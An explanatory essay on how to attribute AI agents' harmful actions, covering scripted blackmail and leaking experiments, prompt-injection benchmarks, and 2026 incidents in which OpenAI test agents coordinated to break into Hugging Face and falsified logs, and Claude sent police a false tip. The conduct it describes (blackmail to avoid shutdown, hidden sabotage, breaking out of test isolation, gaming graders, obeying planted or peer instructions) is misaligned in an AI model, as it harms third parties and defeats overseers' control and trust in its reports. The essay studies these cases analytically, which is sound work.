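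A standard is still necessary when a model proposes the better action. The diagnosing model's input shows that the run failed, so it could tell the support agent to refuse the refund without checking. That would also score 90 points, but the agent had no evidence at the time that the customer wasn't owed the money.

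## Test scenarios that prompt the behaviour they measure

Replay experiments start from a failure and change one step. Researchers who study harmful behaviour often write the whole situation instead, including the messages an agent reads, the pressure on it and the harmful option it could take. If the agent then causes harm, it is unclear how much of the behaviour comes from the model and how much from the script.

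### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known example is Anthropic's set of experiments on *agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025. As VentureBeat reported, the researchers placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where each model could read company email and act without approval. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude threatened to send details of the affair to the board and others unless he cancelled the shutdown.

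Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models could leak a military contractor's blueprints. In a third, they could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die, and most of them did. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic called this third scenario "extremely contrived".

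The researchers also ran *ablations*, which remove one element of a scenario to see whether the behaviour persists. All 16 models leaked documents in at least some runs when their assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction, even if nobody planned to replace them. Models also resorted to blackmail when there was no goal conflict and they had read that their replacement shared their goals. So either pressure alone could be enough. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) takes the second result as a sign that models respond to threats to themselves, not just to their goals. But a model that was continuing a familiar kind of story about a threatened AI might behave the same way.

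The researchers also asked Claude to assess whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged a test. The researchers didn't assign these judgments at random, so whatever led Claude to call a run a test may also have made blackmail less likely. Asking the question may have lowered the rate too, since even 55.1% is well below the 96% found without it.

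Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, report rates for six open-weight models in the same scenarios. The model faced replacement in every run in this table. Within each scenario, the runs differ only in whether the model also had an assigned goal.

| Model | Leaks, with a goal | Leaks, no goal | Blackmails, with a goal | Blackmails, no goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 96% | 4% | 76% | 64% |
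| Qwen 3.5 9B | 76% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Each rate comes from 25 runs, so Qwen 3.5 27B's drop in blackmail could be due to chance, but its drop in leaking is too large for that. The other five models almost never blackmailed under either version, so the script alone doesn't produce the behaviour.

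### What 2026 models do

Newer models rarely fail the original test. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that, according to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on models from several companies and got mostly refusals. It concludes that a real test now needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

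A low rate of misbehaviour can depend on the test scenario as much as a high rate can. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented scenarios similar to the test, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. The researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This lowered misbehaviour in the test scenarios about as much as training on similar scenarios had, using a small fraction of the data. It also generalised better, with better results on a broader assessment.

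Kutasov and colleagues think the original blackmail happened because safety training had covered chat but very little tool use, and that outside the situations it covered, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name was part of the scenario, but it affected behaviour only because of how Anthropic had trained the model.

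New scenarios still produce serious misbehaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a fictional AI laboratory that is about to remove part of a model's ability to represent its own inner states, with an agent running the project's experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them, for example by replacing a file so that the procedure did nothing. Kimi K2.6 made one hidden change in 20 runs. The ten other models made none in 200 runs, though many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs.

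Before Gemini generated any text in these runs, the scenario's files contained messages in which "Gemini" objected to the procedure and the project lead restricted its right to post. Gemini produced the hidden change itself, but the researchers had written the grievance into the scenario.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They searched for scenarios that produced failures, and adjusted this one mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model may have a low rate only because nobody found the version of the scenario that would affect it. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, so suspecting a test didn't make it behave better, though it seemed to have that effect on Claude in 2025.

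### A script or a disposition

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute object to drawing conclusions about models from such stories. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare the research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They point out that the blackmail scenario put strong pressure on the model and blocked other ways of achieving its goal. Anthropic had acknowledged this, writing that "we forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence offstage.

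Researchers can meet part of this objection by changing the scenarios. Every scenario in *The Shadow Self* (2026) includes a safe way to resolve the problem, because otherwise harmful behaviour might show "simply the absence of alternatives". Summerfield and colleagues suggest a different control, which keeps the conflict but makes the story harmless. For example, a model might have instructions to recommend one dessert but information that another is better. If it wavers between desserts as it wavers between shutting down and finishing a task, its wavering over shutdown isn't evidence of a drive to survive.

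But even the original scenario left the model a harmless option, which was to accept its replacement. The script only blocked harmless ways for the model to achieve its goal. In Sergot's terms, the model could have ensured that no blackmail took place.

Defenders of these tests can also reply that a tendency, which philosophers call a *disposition*, always shows itself under particular conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of solubility, which philosophers associate with the claim that something would dissolve if put in water. Sugar in a dry jar is already soluble, so adding water doesn't make it soluble.

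In the refund example, if a tester supplied a stale record every time, the rate of wrong refunds would rise from 7.2% to 72% without any change in the agents' policies. The 72% accurately describes how the agents behave when the record is stale, but to predict how many wrong refunds the shop will make, an engineer also has to know that only 10% of records are stale. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often an AI agent will learn, at about the same time, that it is being replaced and that an executive is having an affair.

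The reply also leaves open which disposition a test has found. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) gives two explanations for a model that resists shutdown. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may be so easy to manipulate that a carefully written prompt could get almost any behaviour from it. Both explanations predict the same result in the original scenario. Researchers can distinguish them by removing the threat and leaving the rest of the scenario unchanged.

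Even that comparison can mislead if researchers have adjusted the scenario until the behaviour appeared. Suppose they try many versions, all with a threat, and keep one with a high rate of misbehaviour. Part of that rate is probably due to wording that happened to encourage misbehaviour. Removing the threat also changes the wording, so the rate is likely to fall even if the threat had no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues call this *circular analysis*. They reduced it by adjusting their scenarios on randomly chosen models and random combinations of conditions, instead of on the combination they expected to be worst.

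How clearly a script presents the harmful option matters a great deal. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 94 conflicts between a goal and a harmful action, and wrote three versions of a simulated mailbox for each:

| What the model had to do | Harmful action |
|---|---|
| Choose, after reading that only the harmful action would preserve its goal | 45.3% |
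| Work this out from messages already open | 25.4% |
| Find the messages and then work it out | 2.8% |

In 84% of the runs behind the last figure, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it, often because it never reached the point of choosing. About 18% of the remaining runs were harmful. A more capable model might find the messages every time, so a low rate of harmful actions in a realistic scenario can reflect a lack of ability as much as good behaviour.

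### Varying the model and the scenario separately

A *factorial design* tests every combination of two or more factors, such as model and scenario. It divides their effects cleanly only if the effects add up. All the rates of misbehaviour in this table are invented:

| Case | Model | Without a threat | With a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | A | 0% | 20% |
| | B | 10% | 30% |
| Effects interact | A | 0% | 20% |
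| | B | 10% | 90% |

In the first case, the threat adds 20 percentage points for either model, and model B is 10 points worse than model A with or without the threat. The difference between A without a threat and B with one is 30 points, 20 due to the scenario and 10 due to the model.

In the second case the same difference is 90 points. Adding the threat alone accounts for 20 and changing the model alone for 10. The other 60 appear only when model B faces a threat, and further runs of these four combinations could not show whether to attribute them to the threat or to the model. Shapley values would split them equally, giving the threat 50 points (the average of 20 and 80) and the model 40 (the average of 10 and 70). This equal split is a convention, and it hides how much the threat's effect depends on the model, adding 20 points for one and 80 for the other.

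Researchers can still use the design to answer narrower questions about how much the threat changes each model's behaviour and how much the choice of model matters in each scenario. A company whose agents will face such threats can learn that choosing A over B would lower the rate of misbehaviour by 70 percentage points. The results also show that whether threats are dangerous depends on the model.

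Whether two effects interact can also depend on the scale used to measure them. A threat might raise one model's rate from 1% to about 8% and another's from 10% to 50%. That adds about 7 percentage points in the first case and 40 in the second, but it multiplies the *odds* (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by about nine in both. Järviniemi and colleagues measured effects on the odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than one from 50% to 54%.

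Järviniemi and colleagues independently varied 12 features of the scenario in 11 environments, testing 23 models over 628,653 runs. Six features were *strategic*, meaning that they affected whether misbehaviour would serve the AI's goals, such as a threat or a conflict of goals. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups explained about the same amount of the variation in behaviour. When a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly affected a model's behaviour in an environment, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time. Whether misbehaviour would work had little effect. This is some evidence that the models weren't misbehaving mainly for the consequences, although the researchers had made this feature less obvious than the others.

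Their statistical model adds up the effects of the 12 features, so it has no term for combinations such as a threat together with a goal conflict. Separate estimates for each AI model do show interactions between model and scenario. Adding irrelevant text increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models and decreased it in Meta's. No change of scale can remove this kind of interaction, because the effects go in opposite directions. The results of Lasnier and colleagues also show an interaction between model and scenario. Removing the assigned goal cut leaking by 92 points for Qwen 3.5 27B and by only 4 for OLMo 3 7B.

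### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

An attacker can also write part of an agent's situation. In *prompt injection*, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other tool output so that the agent will follow them as if they came from its user.

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, tests this in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Each test pairs a legitimate request with an attacker's goal, and *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 such pairs. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes how, after the run, a program checks the final state of the environment and the agent's tool calls against conditions written for that task. The benchmark reports how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved.

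An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in one run. In an example from Lasnier and colleagues, a user asks for a month's total spending, and the list of transactions contains a request to transfer money, planted by an attacker. If the agent reports the correct total and also sends the money, the run counts as both a completed user task and a successful attack.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) compares two rules for counting successful attacks: AgentDojo's strict rule, which requires the attacker's exact goal, and a relaxed one that also counts failed attempts at it. Under the usual system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 never completed an attacker's goal, but in the logs it often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. The researchers therefore added an instruction to act without asking for clarification. The model may have scored zero under the usual prompt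 because it was hesitant about payments in general, and any successes under the new prompt are partly due to the added instruction.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives rates for recent models, counting only cases where the agent reached the planted text and excluding anything the agent also did without the attack. The goal of a *fixed-target* attack is chosen in advance, while the goal of a *near-target* attack is a wrong result close to the user's task.

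| Model | Fixed target, one try | Near target, one try | Near target, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 13.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look equally safe against fixed-target attacks, but near-target attacks succeed four times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. A test with only one kind of attack would not show that the difference between the models depends on the attack. People who can adapt their attacks also find weaknesses in every model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success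 rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it.

The user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks for each test and groups requests by how much they leave for the agent to decide. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the most to the agent, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the request was fully specified.

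### Whose act is obedience?

Obeying planted text can reasonably be counted as the agent's own act, because the agent wrote the tool call and could have ignored the text, as most agents usually do. Lasnier and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They made Qwen 3.5 27B less trusting by adding a learned pattern to its activations, and attacks then succeeded 7.1% of the time instead of 33.6%. The planted text was the same, so the drop came from the change in the model.

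One can just as easily attribute the transfer to the attacker. Without the planted text, the agent wouldn't have sent the money, and the attacker chose where it went. When someone tricks a bank clerk with a forged letter, we say the forger stole the money, although the clerk made the transfer. An agent that mistakes a planted instruction for its user's request is in a similar position to the clerk.

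The planted text and the agent's obedience can both count as causes under the but-for test, since the action would not have happened if either had been missing. Under the guarantee test in stit logic, only the agent brings about the outcome. An attacker whose text works on 14% of attempts doesn't guarantee a payment, whereas an agent that sends one with no further approval does. The attacker only gave the instruction, as Queen Anne did with d'Artagnan, and following it was the agent's own action. Most people would still blame the attacker.

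Counting obedience against the agent makes sense in a benchmark that gives every agent the same attacks, since the purpose is to compare agents. The resulting rate measures how often agents obey under those attacks, not their share of the responsibility.

Blame depends more on what the agent had reason to know. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, a startup founder asked GPT-5.5 to tidy a file of company assets by deleting the record of a $35,000 payment to himself. The agent did so, although it had already read an investor's question about money that seemed to be missing. Lynch and colleagues call the founder "plainly the harmful actor", but also fault the model for helping when it had enough information to stop. An agent that follows planted text after noting that it came from a stranger can be criticised for the same reason, while one that had no way to tell where the text came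 from is much closer to the deceived clerk. A success rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so an investigator has to read the transcript of the run.

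## Two 2026 incidents: OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Claude on live websites

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing took unauthorised actions against real organisations. Unlike in the blackmail scenario, nobody had scripted the harm. But each company chose the tasks, instructions and safeguards, so the results depended on those choices as well as on the agents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

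In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a *flag*, as proof. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. According to KQED, OpenAI told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

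Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had improvised on a shared internal service. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

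No single agent carried out the whole attack. The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible and asked other agents for ideas. Later it asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent with the handle 38148c found and posted working credentials that people had left exposed online. The next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data. A second agent reproduced the method and posted its version, and hundreds of others then left their projects to join. That afternoon another agent was the first to run its own commands on the servers and began coordinating the others.

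Agents also reused work from earlier evaluations. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems.

### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

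| Reason found in the agent's written reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or recordings of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% seemed to be mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% seemed to be mainly trying to find solutions or recordings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on solutions and calls agents' attempts to look them up online a primary driver of the incident. The two motives are hard to separate because a recording of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. But many agents were already confident that their tasks had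 no legitimate solution, which supports METR's reading.

Most of the agents on the board also had the right flag already. Within hours they had worked out how to produce it without using the specified flaw. After reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected a grader to check how they had obtained the flag and fail them. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this. The agents could have submitted the flag and passed, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Like the stale record in the refund example, the paper gave the agents a description that didn't match their situation. But unlike the support agent, they were trying to get away with cheating, and that would have been true even if they had been right about the grader.

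The evidence about motives has several weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol made the classifications, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them in detail. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They also couldn't rerun any agent under different conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved. They had to rely on what the agents wrote about their reasons, and couldn't test whether removing a reason would have changed what the agents did.

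### One agent, a collective, a model or an evaluation

The most direct way to attribute the attack is to name the individual agents that took part. Each one ran separately, and investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. Each could also have stayed out. One agent declined to join after calling the attack "malicious activity", and another carried on but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had broken into, 38148c, which had supplied the stolen credentials, vetoed the idea as social engineering. Such restraint was rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. One cited its peers as a reason to carry on, writing "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

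That rate covers only agents that had found the board. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never found it, so the 700 attackers were a small share of the total. As in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment with hidden messages, a low overall rate may reflect how few agents faced the choice, so it isn't evidence that the others would have refused.

The agents also tampered with the logs that investigators use to determine which actions were theirs. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had falsified the log of what it ran or what the computer returned. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Even so, a harness's log is good evidence of who did what only if the agent can't change it.

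Attributing the break-in to individual agents is less helpful for preventing another. If OpenAI had stopped the agent that founded the board, another agent would probably have started one, just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers. Other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, and OpenAI found that agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. Most of the 700 attackers also made little difference individually, since hundreds of them joined late.

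The case for treating the agents on the board as a group is stronger. They divided the work, claimed ownership of projects and developed rules for putting an action on hold or vetoing it. The founder passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. One wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

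However, the group was far from unified. Agents overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. To meet a formal test for a collective agent, the group would also have to respond to changes in its circumstances as a model of a single agent predicts, and nobody has run that experiment.

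Each agent's messages were part of the other agents' environment. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. In an example from OpenAI, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI describes this as a way for agents to manipulate others into unintended behaviour. This resembles prompt injection, except that the manipulating agent was usually another copy of the same model.

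About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and shared data through channels they weren't supposed to use. Some of this behavior earned a reward, which made it more likely to recur. This is a good reason to attribute the break-in to a disposition that training had strengthened rather than to 700 separate lapses. Kenton and colleagues would go further and count the training process as part of the agent.

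The evaluation mattered too. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Time may explain part of the difference, since an agent stops once it solves its task but keeps exploring if it can't. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board.

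ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw, yet only 22% of the tasks had gone unsolved by every model. One possible explanation is that models obtained some flags by other routes and a grader that checked only the flag counted them as correct. By the standard in Dong and colleagues' audit, the impossible tasks were broken. Broken tasks usually only make scores misleading, but these also gave persistent agents a reason to look for another way to pass.

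OpenAI ran the test without its product safeguards because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that its production harness and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It isn't clear that this would hold for the research model, but these experiments come closest to changing only the environment. Training might have had as large an effect. Impossible tasks may matter much more for a model that rarely gives up than for one that soon does. If so, there is no single correct way to divide the result between the model and the evaluation. An engineer would do better to fix the model and the evaluation than any particular agent.

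### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's incident involved one agent and one form. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and contained a police tip form. The model filled it in as a witness, writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of a suspect.

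Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in a report on unintended actions by its models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of Claude's instructions. They barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". In other cases in Anthropic's report, Claude models exploited security flaws in other organisations' servers or got around limits to obtain data that normally costs money.

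The tip would not have happened without both the model's actions and the evaluation's design. Anthropic chose to use live pages, selected them at random and left forms out of its list of prohibitions. Without live access, no tip could have reached the police. But the gap in the instructions explains only why Claude submitted a form. The task did not require it to invent a sighting, and it could have picked a harmless task on the same page, such as finding the date of the crime. One could also argue that a false statement in a murder case is "destructive", in which case Claude broke its instructions.

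Luck limited the damage, because the police department's system flagged the tip as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". On Broersen's view, the model's choice was as wrong as it would have been if the tip had reached a detective. The delay was a separate failure, and Anthropic is responsible for it because the model had no part in checking the logs.

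Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This removes one cause but doesn't change the model's tendency to invent a witness statement. A company can reasonably choose the fastest repair, but that choice isn't evidence that the environment was mainly to blame.

In earlier incidents, Claude took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. It may have attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated. Anthropic tested this by replaying a transcript edited to make the setting look less like a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. This suggests that a mistaken belief about the setting doesn't fully explain the behaviour, at least in that case.

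Anthropic's account of those earlier incidents also differs from OpenAI's on whether agents worked together. Anthropic says each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done, and in some cases tried to stop the task. It considers such incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The Philadelphia tip is evidence against extending that reassurance to other kinds of harm, because the task there had nothing to do with hacking.

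Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company introduced after the cybersecurity incidents. When a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, because the model in that test was supposed to be online and filled in a form that anyone could use.

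### What California alleges against OpenAI

A court can hold a company liable without first deciding which of its agents acted. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of deceiving the public about safety. He argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law, and is asking a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

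No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general's office.

California claims that a lack of safeguards caused the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). It also claims that OpenAI was at fault because it should have foreseen the attack, which the attorney general calls "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The claim about fault depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known, rather than on what its agents knew. The
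 same distinction between what someone knew and what they should have known determined how much to blame Chockler and Halpern's doctor.

OpenAI's technical report contains evidence on both sides. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an improvised board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed the board and closed some of the routes they had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later.

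In its defence, OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for responding to the outage did not understand the significance of the board, and that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. It attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The warnings make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen agents communicating or getting online. It is less clear whether the warnings made an attack on another company foreseeable. In May, agents had already used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face, but an event in a company's records doesn't prove that anyone there knew about it at the time.

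Bonta also cites two later OpenAI publications. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Neither can show what OpenAI knew in July. They are more relevant to whether the danger is continuing, which matters if a judge is to order changes.

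### Blaming the AI, and counting AIs

OpenAI has described the incident as a warning that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". In lawsuits over harm from an AI system, California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault, so the law doesn't make developers liable for everything their agents do. But they can't escape liability just by pointing to the agent's choice, much as the but-for test allows both an agent's action and a missing safeguard to be causes of the same harm.

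The law paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of identification the law could use when an AI system causes harm. *Thin* identification connects the AI's action to a human or company behind it, which is enough to hold developers and users liable. *Thick* identification picks out the AI itself as a distinct agent that lasts over time and has coherent goals. The paper argues that the law will also need thick identification to influence AI agents directly, because a penalty has no effect on an agent that can copy itself, merge with others or disappear.

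Thin identification is easy in both incidents. Every agent at Hugging Face can be traced to OpenAI, and the false tip to Anthropic, however one counts the agents. Thick identification is much harder for the July agents. A handle on the board usually belonged to one run, but that run could end and pass its work to another. There were 700 attackers if each run counts as one, two if each model does, and one if the whole board does.

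As a solution, the paper proposes a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, so the law could apply to the company without anyone having to decide how many AIs were inside it. The AIs running it would have a reason to keep out others that might waste its assets or expose it to lawsuits, so they would partly maintain the company's boundary themselves.

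The July agents had no property to protect, and they freely shared tools and credentials with agents working on different tasks. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. Agents could use the signatures to check that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not to find out who had authorised that agent to act. At least one agent followed a signed message without checking the signature.
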